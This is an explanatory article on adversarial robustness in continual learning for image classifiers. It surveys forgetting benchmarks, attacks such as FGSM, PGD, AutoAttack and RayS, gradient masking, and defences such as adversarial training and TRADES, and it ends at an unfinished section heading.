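# Adversarial attacks and defences in continual learning

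## Continual learning and adversarial examples

Continual learning means training one neural network on tasks that arrive in sequence, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Adversarial attacks are deliberate changes to a network's inputs or training data that make the network fail. Each subject has a large literature, but researchers have studied them together only since about 2020. The combination matters in practice because a company that adds new categories to an image classifier wants it to keep recognising the old ones and to keep any protection it had against attacks.

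### Training in sequence

Ordinary training shuffles all the data together. The training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are), and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. In continual learning, the batches come only from the first task, then only from the second, and so on. During the second task, the loss doesn't measure errors on the first, so the weights drift away from the values that worked for the first. The usual result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

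In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes made while learning a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed instead that even a little training on new data caused drastic forgetting in simple networks. Lack of capacity does not explain this, because the same network can learn both tasks when their examples alternate. The common solution in industry is to retrain from scratch on all the data, but this is expensive, and privacy rules or storage limits can make it impossible.

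Split-CIFAR10 is a benchmark used throughout this literature. The underlying dataset, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers split it into five tasks of two classes each. In the dataset's own order, these are airplane and automobile, bird and cat, deer and dog, frog and horse, and ship and truck.

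The benchmark's difficulty depends on what the network receives at test time. In the task-incremental setting, it receives the image and the task's identity, so if a picture of a cat comes labelled "task 2", the network only has to choose between bird and cat. In the class-incremental setting, it receives only the image and must choose among all ten classes. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes these two settings from a third, domain-incremental setting, in which the classes stay the same but the kind of input changes.

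Accuracy is much lower in the class-incremental setting than in the task-incremental one. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on Split-CIFAR10 with 50 passes over each task. Plain sequential training ended at 19.62% accuracy averaged over the five tasks in the class-incremental setting and 61.02% in the task-incremental one. Joint training, which uses all tasks' data at once and serves as the upper reference point, reached 92.20% and 98.31%. The 19.62% is close to the 20% that a network would score if it recognised every ship and truck, the two classes in the final task, and labelled every other image as one of those two. The 61.02% is only 11 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The class-incremental setting is harder partly because classes from different tasks,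 such as cats and trucks, never appear in the same stretch of training, so the network gets no direct practice at telling them apart.

### Methods against forgetting

Five families of methods serve as baselines in the work on robustness.

Weight regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the loss for task $K$ gains the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_i F^{(k)}_{i}\left(\theta_i-\hat\theta^{(k)}_i\right)^2$$

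where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\hat\theta^{(k)}_i$ is its value at the end of task $k$, $F^{(k)}_{i}$ estimates its importance for that task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses a similar penalty but builds up its importance estimates during training, where EWC computes them afterwards.

Replay methods store a small number of earlier examples and mix them into later training. Experience replay (ER) stores images with their labels. Dark experience replay (DER) stores images with the logits the network gave them (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) and penalises the squared distance between the stored logits and the current ones. iCaRL also uses its stored images at test time. It averages the network's internal features over the stored images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

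Gradient constraint methods also need a memory, but they use it to check each update. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which computes the loss gradient $g$ for the new data and a gradient $g_k$ for the stored examples of each old task. If $\langle g, g_k\rangle \ge 0$ for every $k$, the update should not raise the loss on any old task, so GEM applies it. Otherwise, GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that meets all the conditions. A-GEM reduces computation by imposing a single condition, based on the average gradient over the whole memory.

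Gradient projection restricts weight updates more strictly. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) removes the components of each update that lie along the stored gradient directions of old tasks. Gradient projection memory (GPM) instead stores the main directions of each layer's inputs. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain the reason in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*. If $X$ holds a layer's inputs from an old task and the weight change satisfies $X\,\Delta W = 0$, the layer's output on those inputs stays exactly the same. GPM enforces this only approximately, because exact equality in every direction would leave no room to learn.

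Distillation from the previous model needs no old images. In learning without forgetting (LwF), a copy of the old network assigns class probabilities to the new task's images, and a penalty keeps the updated network's outputs close to those probabilities. The families of methods overlap, since iCaRL contains a distillation term and DER can equally count as distillation on stored images.

Buzzega and colleagues ran most of these methods under the same conditions on Split-CIFAR10. The figures below are average accuracy, in per cent, after the last task. Methods that use a memory could store 200 images.

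| Method | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.62 | 61.02 |
| Online EWC (one running penalty) | 19.49 | 68.29 |
| SI | 19.48 | 68.05 |
| A-GEM | 20.04 | 83.88 |
| GEM | 25.54 | 90.44 |
| ER | 44.79 | 91.19 |
| iCaRL | 49.02 | 88.99 |
| DER | 61.93 | 91.40 |
| Joint training | 92.20 | 98.31 |

Weight regularisation gives no benefit in the class-incremental column, and LwF, at 19.61%, does no better. Van de Ven and Tolias found the same difference between settings on handwritten digits, where EWC scored 98.64% with the task's identity and 20.01% without it. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting" therefore means little without the setting. Memory size also matters. With 5,120 stored images, about a tenth of the training set, ER rises to 82.47% and DER to 83.81% in the class-incremental setting.

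### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Two metrics do most of the work in this field, and both come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Final average accuracy and backward transfer are

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{T,j}\qquad\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

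Backward transfer compares each earlier task's accuracy at the end of the sequence with its accuracy just after the network learned it. The last task drops out, having had no time to decay. An invented example with three tasks (accuracies in per cent):

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 95 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 70 | 92 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 50 | 74 | 94 |

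The average accuracy over the bottom row is (50 + 74 + 94) / 3 ≈ 72.7%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on task 1 and from 92% to 74% on task 2, so backward transfer is (−45 − 18) / 2 = −31.5 percentage points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call large negative backward transfer catastrophic forgetting. A positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones.

Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough alone. A second network might score 95% on task 1, 68% on task 2 and 55% on task 3, and lose none of that accuracy later. Its average accuracy is again 72.7%, but its backward transfer is zero because it barely adapts to new tasks and so forgets nothing. Researchers call this tension between learning new tasks and retaining old ones the stability–plasticity dilemma, and it also appears in real results. With 200 stored images, Buzzega and colleagues measured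 class-incremental backward transfer of −61.24 for ER and −28.72 for iCaRL. iCaRL lost less than half as much, but its final accuracy was only about four points higher (see the table above). Plain sequential training had a backward transfer of −96.39, an almost total loss of each earlier task.

### Adversarial examples

Everything so far concerns clean accuracy, that is, accuracy on unaltered test images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets it wrong. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a classifier with loss $\mathcal{L}$, the attacker looks for

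$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{x'\,:\;\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\mathcal{L}(x',y)$$

which is the version of the image, among all those close enough to the original, on which the network does worst. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm defines "close enough" by the largest single change, $\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|$. If three pixel values of 100, 150 and 200 become 108, 142 and 200, the ℓ∞ distance is 8, however many other values also moved by up to 8. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget in this literature, 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, lets each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values shift by at most eight steps. Some studies use the ℓ2 norm instead, the ordinary straight-line distance, which allows a larger change to a few pixels if the rest stay put.

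*Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning*, Carta's lecture slides for a continual learning course, uses a linear model to give the standard intuition for why such small changes matter. If the score is $w^\top x$, a perturbation $\delta$ adds $w^\top\delta$ to it. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign adds $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) per input, the score moves by about 4.8. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but many common ones behave linearly over short distances. Carta calls this explanation a hypothesis, which is probably the best way to treat it.

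An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, and use it to change the image in ways that increase the loss. One option for a black-box attacker, who doesn't have the weights, is to build adversarial examples against a different model, and many of these transfer to the target in practice. White-box access is the harder test for a defence, and most experiments on continual learners assume it.

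Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs that a named attack has altered within a stated budget. The attack's name is part of the definition because no attack is certain to find the true maximum in the formula above. A stronger attack may succeed where a weak one fails, so measured robust accuracy is generally an upper bound on the true value.

All of this happens at test time, after training has produced the weights. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. Carta lists continual learning among the settings vulnerable to poisoning, along with others in which a system keeps collecting data from users. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026), for instance, describes an attacker planting manipulated training examples in one round of updates to damage what the network can learn in later rounds. Poisoning and test-time attacks need different defences, and most research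 on robust continual learning deals with test-time attacks.

### A defence stored in changing weights

Methods against forgetting give no protection by themselves. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, trained iCaRL on CIFAR-10 in five class-incremental stages with 2,000 stored images. Clean accuracy at the end was 67.17%. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 1.00% under PGD, an attack that follows the input gradient in repeated small steps, and 0.00% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard battery. (The clean figure is higher than any that Buzzega and colleagues obtained from iCaRL on this dataset, even with 5,120 stored images. Training details differ between papers, and comparisons across them are shaky.)

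The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. The resulting robustness depends on those weights, which the next task will change. A method that preserves clean accuracy may not preserve robustness. Replaying clean images or using a GPM projection keeps the network's predictions roughly unchanged on the old images, but robustness requires correct predictions at every point within $\varepsilon$ of those images. The network can still classify an old image correctly while misclassifying points near the edge of that region.

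Ru and colleagues found in their experiments that robustness a defence had built up on earlier data disappeared easily once the weights adapted to new tasks. Bai and colleagues call this the catastrophic forgetting of adversarial robustness, or robustness forgetting. In *SHIELD* (2025), Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues still described continual learning under adversarial conditions as an open problem, on the grounds that existing methods tend to sacrifice robustness, scalability or both. The two fields share the question of whether a network can keep learning without losing its robustness, and how much clean accuracy it would lose and how much memory and computation it would need to do so.

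## The attacks used to test continual learners

Most tests of continual learners use attacks designed for networks that are trained once and then stay fixed. These attacks differ in how thoroughly they search the region within the perturbation budget, so the same network can score well under one and close to zero under another.

### FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the adversarial example as

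$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The attacker computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

For example, suppose a classifier has weights $w=(1,-2)$ and gives the positive label whenever the score $w^\top x$ is above zero. The input $x=(0.6,\,0.2)$ belongs to the positive class and its score is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, so the classifier labels it correctly. The loss on a positive example rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the input are $(-1,+1)$, the opposite of the weights' signs. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, FGSM moves the input to $(0.5,\,0.3)$. The new score is $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, so the classifier now labels the input negative.

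The score fell by $0.1\times(1+2)=0.3$. This is $\varepsilon$ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which matches the formula $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ given earlier for linear models. No other change within the budget lowers the score further, so FGSM is exact for linear models. On a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

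FGSM is only an approximation for deep networks, though often a good enough one. At the same budget, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took such results as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against that explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow different linear functions in different regions of the input space. In that study, images and their FGSM versions fell in different regions, and the networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The gradient at the original image can therefore become inaccurate before the pixels have moved by $\varepsilon$.

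### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the image to the permitted region. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection simply resets any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted value. Take a pixel value of 100, a budget of eight steps on the 0–255 scale and a step size of two. Four steps upwards bring it to 108. A fifth would make it 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. If the sign of the gradient then changes, the value drops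 to 106. "PGD-20" means twenty such steps. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

Attackers often run PGD from several random points within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 such points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better.

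The conjecture proved too optimistic for many later defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures largely to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. They also found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* (2023) calls the number of steps a crucial factor in PGD's strength, which is true when there are few steps, but a hundred badly sized steps may achieve little more than ten.

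### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It runs for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-T uses the same procedure with a different loss and aims in turn at nine wrong classes, with 100 steps for each.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again for nine target classes.
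- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's output scores but no gradients, and it may query the network 5,000 times.

The automatic step size $\eta$ starts at $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same since the last checkpoint without any improvement in the best loss. It then resumes from the best point so far. Each update also carries over part of the previous one:

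$$z^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^k+\eta^k\nabla f(x^k)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^k+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\right)$$

Here $f$ is the loss under attack, and for ℓ∞ budgets the sign of the gradient replaces the gradient itself.

The second loss exists because cross-entropy gives no usable gradient when a network is very confident. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The network then assigns it a probability of about 0.67, which leaves plenty of gradient to follow. Now multiply all logits by 100. The network makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability of every other class is at most about $10^{-43}$, and the gradient rounds to zero in practice. PGD stalls even though the network is no harder to fool. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

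$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it equals $-(2-1)/(2-0)=-0.5$ both before and after the multiplication. APGD-T uses a variant of this loss that names a target class.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combination matters because each attack can fail badly alone. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under APGD-T. Another stayed at its clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB-T but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. For 48 of 49 defended models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences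 and don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

### RayS, which needs only the predicted label

Real attackers often have no access to weights or scores. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, described an attack for the case in which the attacker can submit an image and see only the predicted label. With no scores, there is no gradual signal to follow, so RayS instead measures how far the image can move in a given direction before the label changes:

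$$g(d)=\min\left\{r>0: f\!\left(x+r\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert_2}\right)\ne y\right\},\qquad d\in\{-1,+1\}^{D}$$

Here $f$ returns the predicted label and $D$ is the number of pixel values. Every entry of the direction $d$ is plus or minus one, so all pixel values change by the same amount, as they do in FGSM. Chen and Gu chose these directions because PGD's solutions mostly lie along them too.

The search starts with every entry of the direction at $+1$. RayS reverses the signs across the whole image, then in each half, each quarter and so on. After each reversal, a single query checks whether the new direction gives a wrong label at the shortest distance found so far. If it doesn't, RayS discards the direction. If it does, a binary search (repeated halving of the interval) finds the shorter distance. In the two-input classifier from above, raising both inputs together flips the label once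 each has moved by 0.2. If the first input is lowered instead, the label flips once each has moved by about 0.067, which is within the budget of 0.1.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images with a median of 343.5 queries, and white-box PGD succeeded on all of them. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues) used RayS as an extra check on a defended network. Attackers can also try examples made on an earlier version of a continual learner, which may still work on a later one.

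### Budgets in the continual learning papers

The table lists the attacks and ℓ∞ budgets in four studies. Permuted MNIST and Rotated MNIST are sequences of tasks built from images of handwritten digits. Each task in Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels in its own way, and tasks in Rotated MNIST rotate the images.

| Study | Data | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 25/255 | 40/255, step 2/255 | 20/255 |
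| Ru and colleagues | Split-CIFAR100 | 4/255 | 4/255, step 1/255 | 2/255 |
| Ru and colleagues | Split-miniImageNet | 2/255 | 4/255, step 1/255 | 2/255 |
| Mi and colleagues | Split-CIFAR10 and Split-CIFAR100 | – | 8/255, 20 steps of 2/255 | 8/255 |
| Bai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Khan and colleagues | MNIST | not stated | not stated | – |

Mi and colleagues give the perturbation limit of 8/255 and the step size only for training. The table lists the same values for testing, an assumption based on usual practice. Ru and colleagues give PGD's step size but not its number of steps. Krukowski and colleagues also tested with PGD and AutoAttack.

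Ru and colleagues' AutoAttack score on Split-CIFAR100 cannot be compared directly with one from Mi and colleagues, because Ru and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to two steps, while Mi and colleagues allowed eight. The settings also differ, since Ru and colleagues gave each task its own classifier, while Mi and colleagues also tested without giving the model the task's identity. Scores within one row of the table are not always directly comparable either, because AutoAttack had half of PGD's budget on both MNIST variants and on Split-CIFAR100. On those datasets, the difference between the two scores understates how much stronger AutoAttack is.

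Ru and colleagues say they chose small budgets because, at the usual sizes, every method they tried, including their own, lost much of its robustness after only two or three new tasks. Smaller budgets made differences between methods visible. This is a reasonable way to rank methods, but the ranking may not hold at 8/255. The MNIST budgets are also well below the 0.3 (about 77/255) used to test MNIST models by Croce and Hein and by Chen and Gu.

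Other kinds of data need different budgets. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies PGD to a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the model, and limits the ℓ2 norm of the change. Such a limit cannot be converted into a pixel budget.

### Undefended continual learners

In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) attacked eight undefended methods for reducing forgetting. All experiments used MNIST. In the task-incremental setting, the network learned five tasks of two digits each. In the class-incremental setting, it started with two digits and then learned one more at a time. For the domain-incremental setting, the paper describes both permuted digits and a division into two groups of five digits, so the design is unclear. Khan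 and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Each had an untargeted form, where any wrong label counts as success, and a targeted form, where the attacker wants one particular label. The table gives the percentage accuracy of selected methods after untargeted attacks. Deep generative replay (DGR) trains a second network to imitate old examples and replays the imitations.

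| Setting and method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental, EWC | 98.5 | 74.9 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Task-incremental, LwF | 99.4 | 85.4 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Task-incremental, DGR | 99.5 | 46.2 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| Domain-incremental, EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | – |
| Domain-incremental, LwF | 73.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Domain-incremental, DGR | 96.3 | 1.0 | 18.8 | – |
| Class-incremental, iCaRL | 90.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

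These figures involve some interpretation. The paper labels all its attack results as reductions in accuracy. That fits the task-incremental results, and the table subtracts them from clean accuracy. It can't be right in the other two settings, because a reduction of 0.0 would mean that FGSM had no effect, and Khan and colleagues present it as a success. The figure of 10.0% for iCaRL under targeted CW supports reading those results as the accuracy left after the attack. If an attacker makes the network give every digit the same label, it is still correct on the roughly one-tenth of digits that have that label.

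Khan and colleagues conclude that an attacker can push any class from any task into any other class, and their results broadly support this for undefended networks on MNIST. They also claim that continual learning is especially vulnerable, but they report no attacks on a jointly trained network for comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that ordinary undefended networks also fail such tests on MNIST. Bai and colleagues report 1.00% accuracy for iCaRL on CIFAR-10 under PGD, which shows that the weakness isn't confined to digits but doesn't provide the missing comparison.

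The study's results also don't support a ranking of the three settings. iCaRL is the only method in the class-incremental test and doesn't appear in the other two, and without stated budgets we can't tell whether the attacks were equally strong. The zeros under CW mean less than they seem to, because CW as the paper defines it minimises the size of the change without limiting it, and an attack with no limit can eventually fool any network. Khan and colleagues also report that older tasks were easier to attack than recent ones. This is plausible, but forgetting already lowers clean accuracy on older tasks, and an image that the network barely classifies correctly needs only a smaller change to be misclassified.

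### Natural noise is a separate problem

"Robustness" in this literature sometimes means resistance to poor images, but a method that resists these may not resist adversarial attacks, and vice versa. *Dynamic Siamese Expansion Framework for Improving Robustness in Online Continual Learning* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) motivates its method with the noise that lighting and surroundings cause in autonomous driving, then reports results under adversarial attacks.

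Random noise is equally likely to push the inputs in any direction. In the two-input classifier, the four ways to move both inputs by 0.1 change the score by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The average change is zero, and only one of the four flips the label. With thousands of pixels, the chance that random signs line up with the gradient is negligible. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on random noise with adversarial training on MNIST. After ordinary training, a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training, in a larger version of the network, reduced it to 17.9%.

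Robustness to adversarial attacks doesn't reliably give robustness to natural changes either. A network that is truly robust within $\varepsilon$ will withstand any noise within that limit, but natural changes are often much larger. Dimming an image by 20% lowers a pixel value of 200 to 160, which is five times the usual budget of eight steps.

### Gradient masking

High robust accuracy may mean only that the attack failed. Under gradient masking, gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. The overconfident logits described above are one cause of masking, and attacks that use no gradients give the clearest evidence of it. Chen and Gu tested five defended CIFAR-10 networks, all trained with some form of adversarial training, on 1,000 images at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

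| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 46.9 |

An attack that uses only a network's predicted labels, such as RayS, should find fewer errors than one that uses its weights, such as PGD. RayS did find fewer on the first two networks, but on the other three it found about 18 to 28 percentage points more. The three networks that seemed most robust under PGD were the least robust of the five under RayS. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack lowered accuracy further, to 36.64% for feature scattering and 36.45% for adversarial interpolation.

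A large gap between results under PGD and AutoAttack is the same warning sign, and readers can check for it in most continual learning papers. In Ru and colleagues' MNIST experiments, GEM looks robust under PGD but collapses under AutoAttack. The gap was small for Mi and colleagues' baseline, experience replay with adversarial training. With 200 stored images on Split-CIFAR10 in the class-incremental setting, the baseline scored 17.86% under PGD-20 and 16.94% under AutoAttack.

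A result is also suspect when a one-step attack beats an iterative one at the same or a larger budget. PGD can reach any perturbation that FGSM can, so it should find at least as many errors. In Khan and colleagues' domain- and class-incremental results, however, FGSM caused more errors than PGD. The same happened in one of Ru and colleagues' results on Permuted MNIST, where a network trained with GPM scored 65.7% under FGSM at 25/255 and 72.9% under PGD at 40/255. Masking could explain this, but so could too few PGD steps. At 2/255 per step, PGD needs 20 steps to reach a limit of 40/255, so a shorter run would never use its full budget.

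True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered image always lies within the attack's budget. Yet on Split-CIFAR100, Ru and colleagues report 19.4% clean accuracy for plain sequential training and 46.5% under FGSM. The other seven methods in that comparison show the same reversal. Whatever the cause, the FGSM results on that dataset are weak evidence of robustness, and the PGD and AutoAttack results are more useful.

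Mi and colleagues' task-incremental results show a similar reversal. On Split-CIFAR100 with 2,000 stored images, experience replay with adversarial training scored 21.16% under PGD-20 and 24.04% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. A possible explanation is that the attack didn't match the setting. If AutoAttack changes a label from "cat" to "truck" and then stops, it counts the image as broken. But if the network can only choose among the task's classes, and "truck" isn't one of them, it may still predict "cat".

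Even AutoAttack is a generic test, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which they tailor to the defence being tested. Mi and colleagues' defence adjusts the logits during training. The preprint of their paper, *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023), describes versions of PGD-20 and AutoAttack that make the same adjustment while searching for adversarial examples. The defence withstood these attacks, but this adds little evidence of robustness because the adjustment made the attacks, particularly AutoAttack, weaker than the standard versions.

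### Averages over tasks

Robust accuracy averaged over tasks can mislead even when it is measured correctly. In the class-incremental setting with $T$ equally large tasks, a network that can classify only the last task's examples scores up to $100/T$ per cent. This limit is 20% with five tasks, the level already seen on Split-CIFAR10, and 10% with ten.

When Mi and colleagues added adversarial training to plain sequential training, robust accuracy under PGD-20 averaged 15.65% across five tasks. A network that scored about 78% on the last task and zero on the other four would have the same average, and the measured forgetting of nearly 70 percentage points fits that pattern better than modest robustness on all five. Replaying 200 stored images raised the average to only 17.86%, below the 20% that perfect robustness on the last task alone would give.

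This level also changes during training. After $t$ tasks it is $100/t$, so the average accuracy of a network that performs only its latest task can fall from 100% to 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. The curve looks like gradual forgetting, although the network lost each task completely as soon as the next one arrived. Backward transfer and the accuracies for individual tasks both reveal the difference.

In the task-incremental setting with two classes per task, guessing on clean images gives an expected accuracy of 50%. Robust accuracy can fall to zero, because an attacker who knows the correct class can push the network towards the other one every time.

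## Defences built into training

Researchers usually try to make a continual learner robust by adding a defence designed for ordinary training to a method for reducing forgetting. Ru and colleagues did this with input gradient regularisation, adversarial training and defensive distillation. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi and colleagues used standard adversarial training, TRADES and three other variants.

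### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'_i\,:\;\|x'_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta,x'_i,y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, in which PGD alters every image in a batch to raise the loss under the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, since moving the weights against the gradient at the worst-case input also reduces the inner maximum. Real networks aren't smooth, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

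A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% clean accuracy.

Replacing PGD with FGSM greatly reduces the computation needed for training. This works reasonably well when the allowed perturbations are small, because the loss is then close to linear. With large perturbations, Mądry and colleagues found that the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Ru and colleagues use FGSM, so some of the weakness under PGD in their tests could come from the defence rather than from later tasks.

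Adversarial training leaves the network with correct answers on most attacked training images. It gives no guarantee for new images or stronger attacks.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. Some inputs are wrong before any attack. Others are right but lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part. In the form that Mi and colleagues use, it is

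$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the prediction within the budget, whether or not the prediction is right, and doesn't use the label. The search for $x'$ has to start from a slightly shifted image, because the divergence is zero at $x$ itself and so is its gradient.

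Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show that the two aims can conflict. Cut a line into strips of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can move every point into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The weight $\beta$ controls the same trade-off in practice, as these CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 show (accuracy in per cent, budget 0.031):

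| $\beta$ | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

TRADES therefore aims for flatness around each input, meaning that the prediction, and with it the loss, changes little anywhere within the budget.

### Input gradient regularisation

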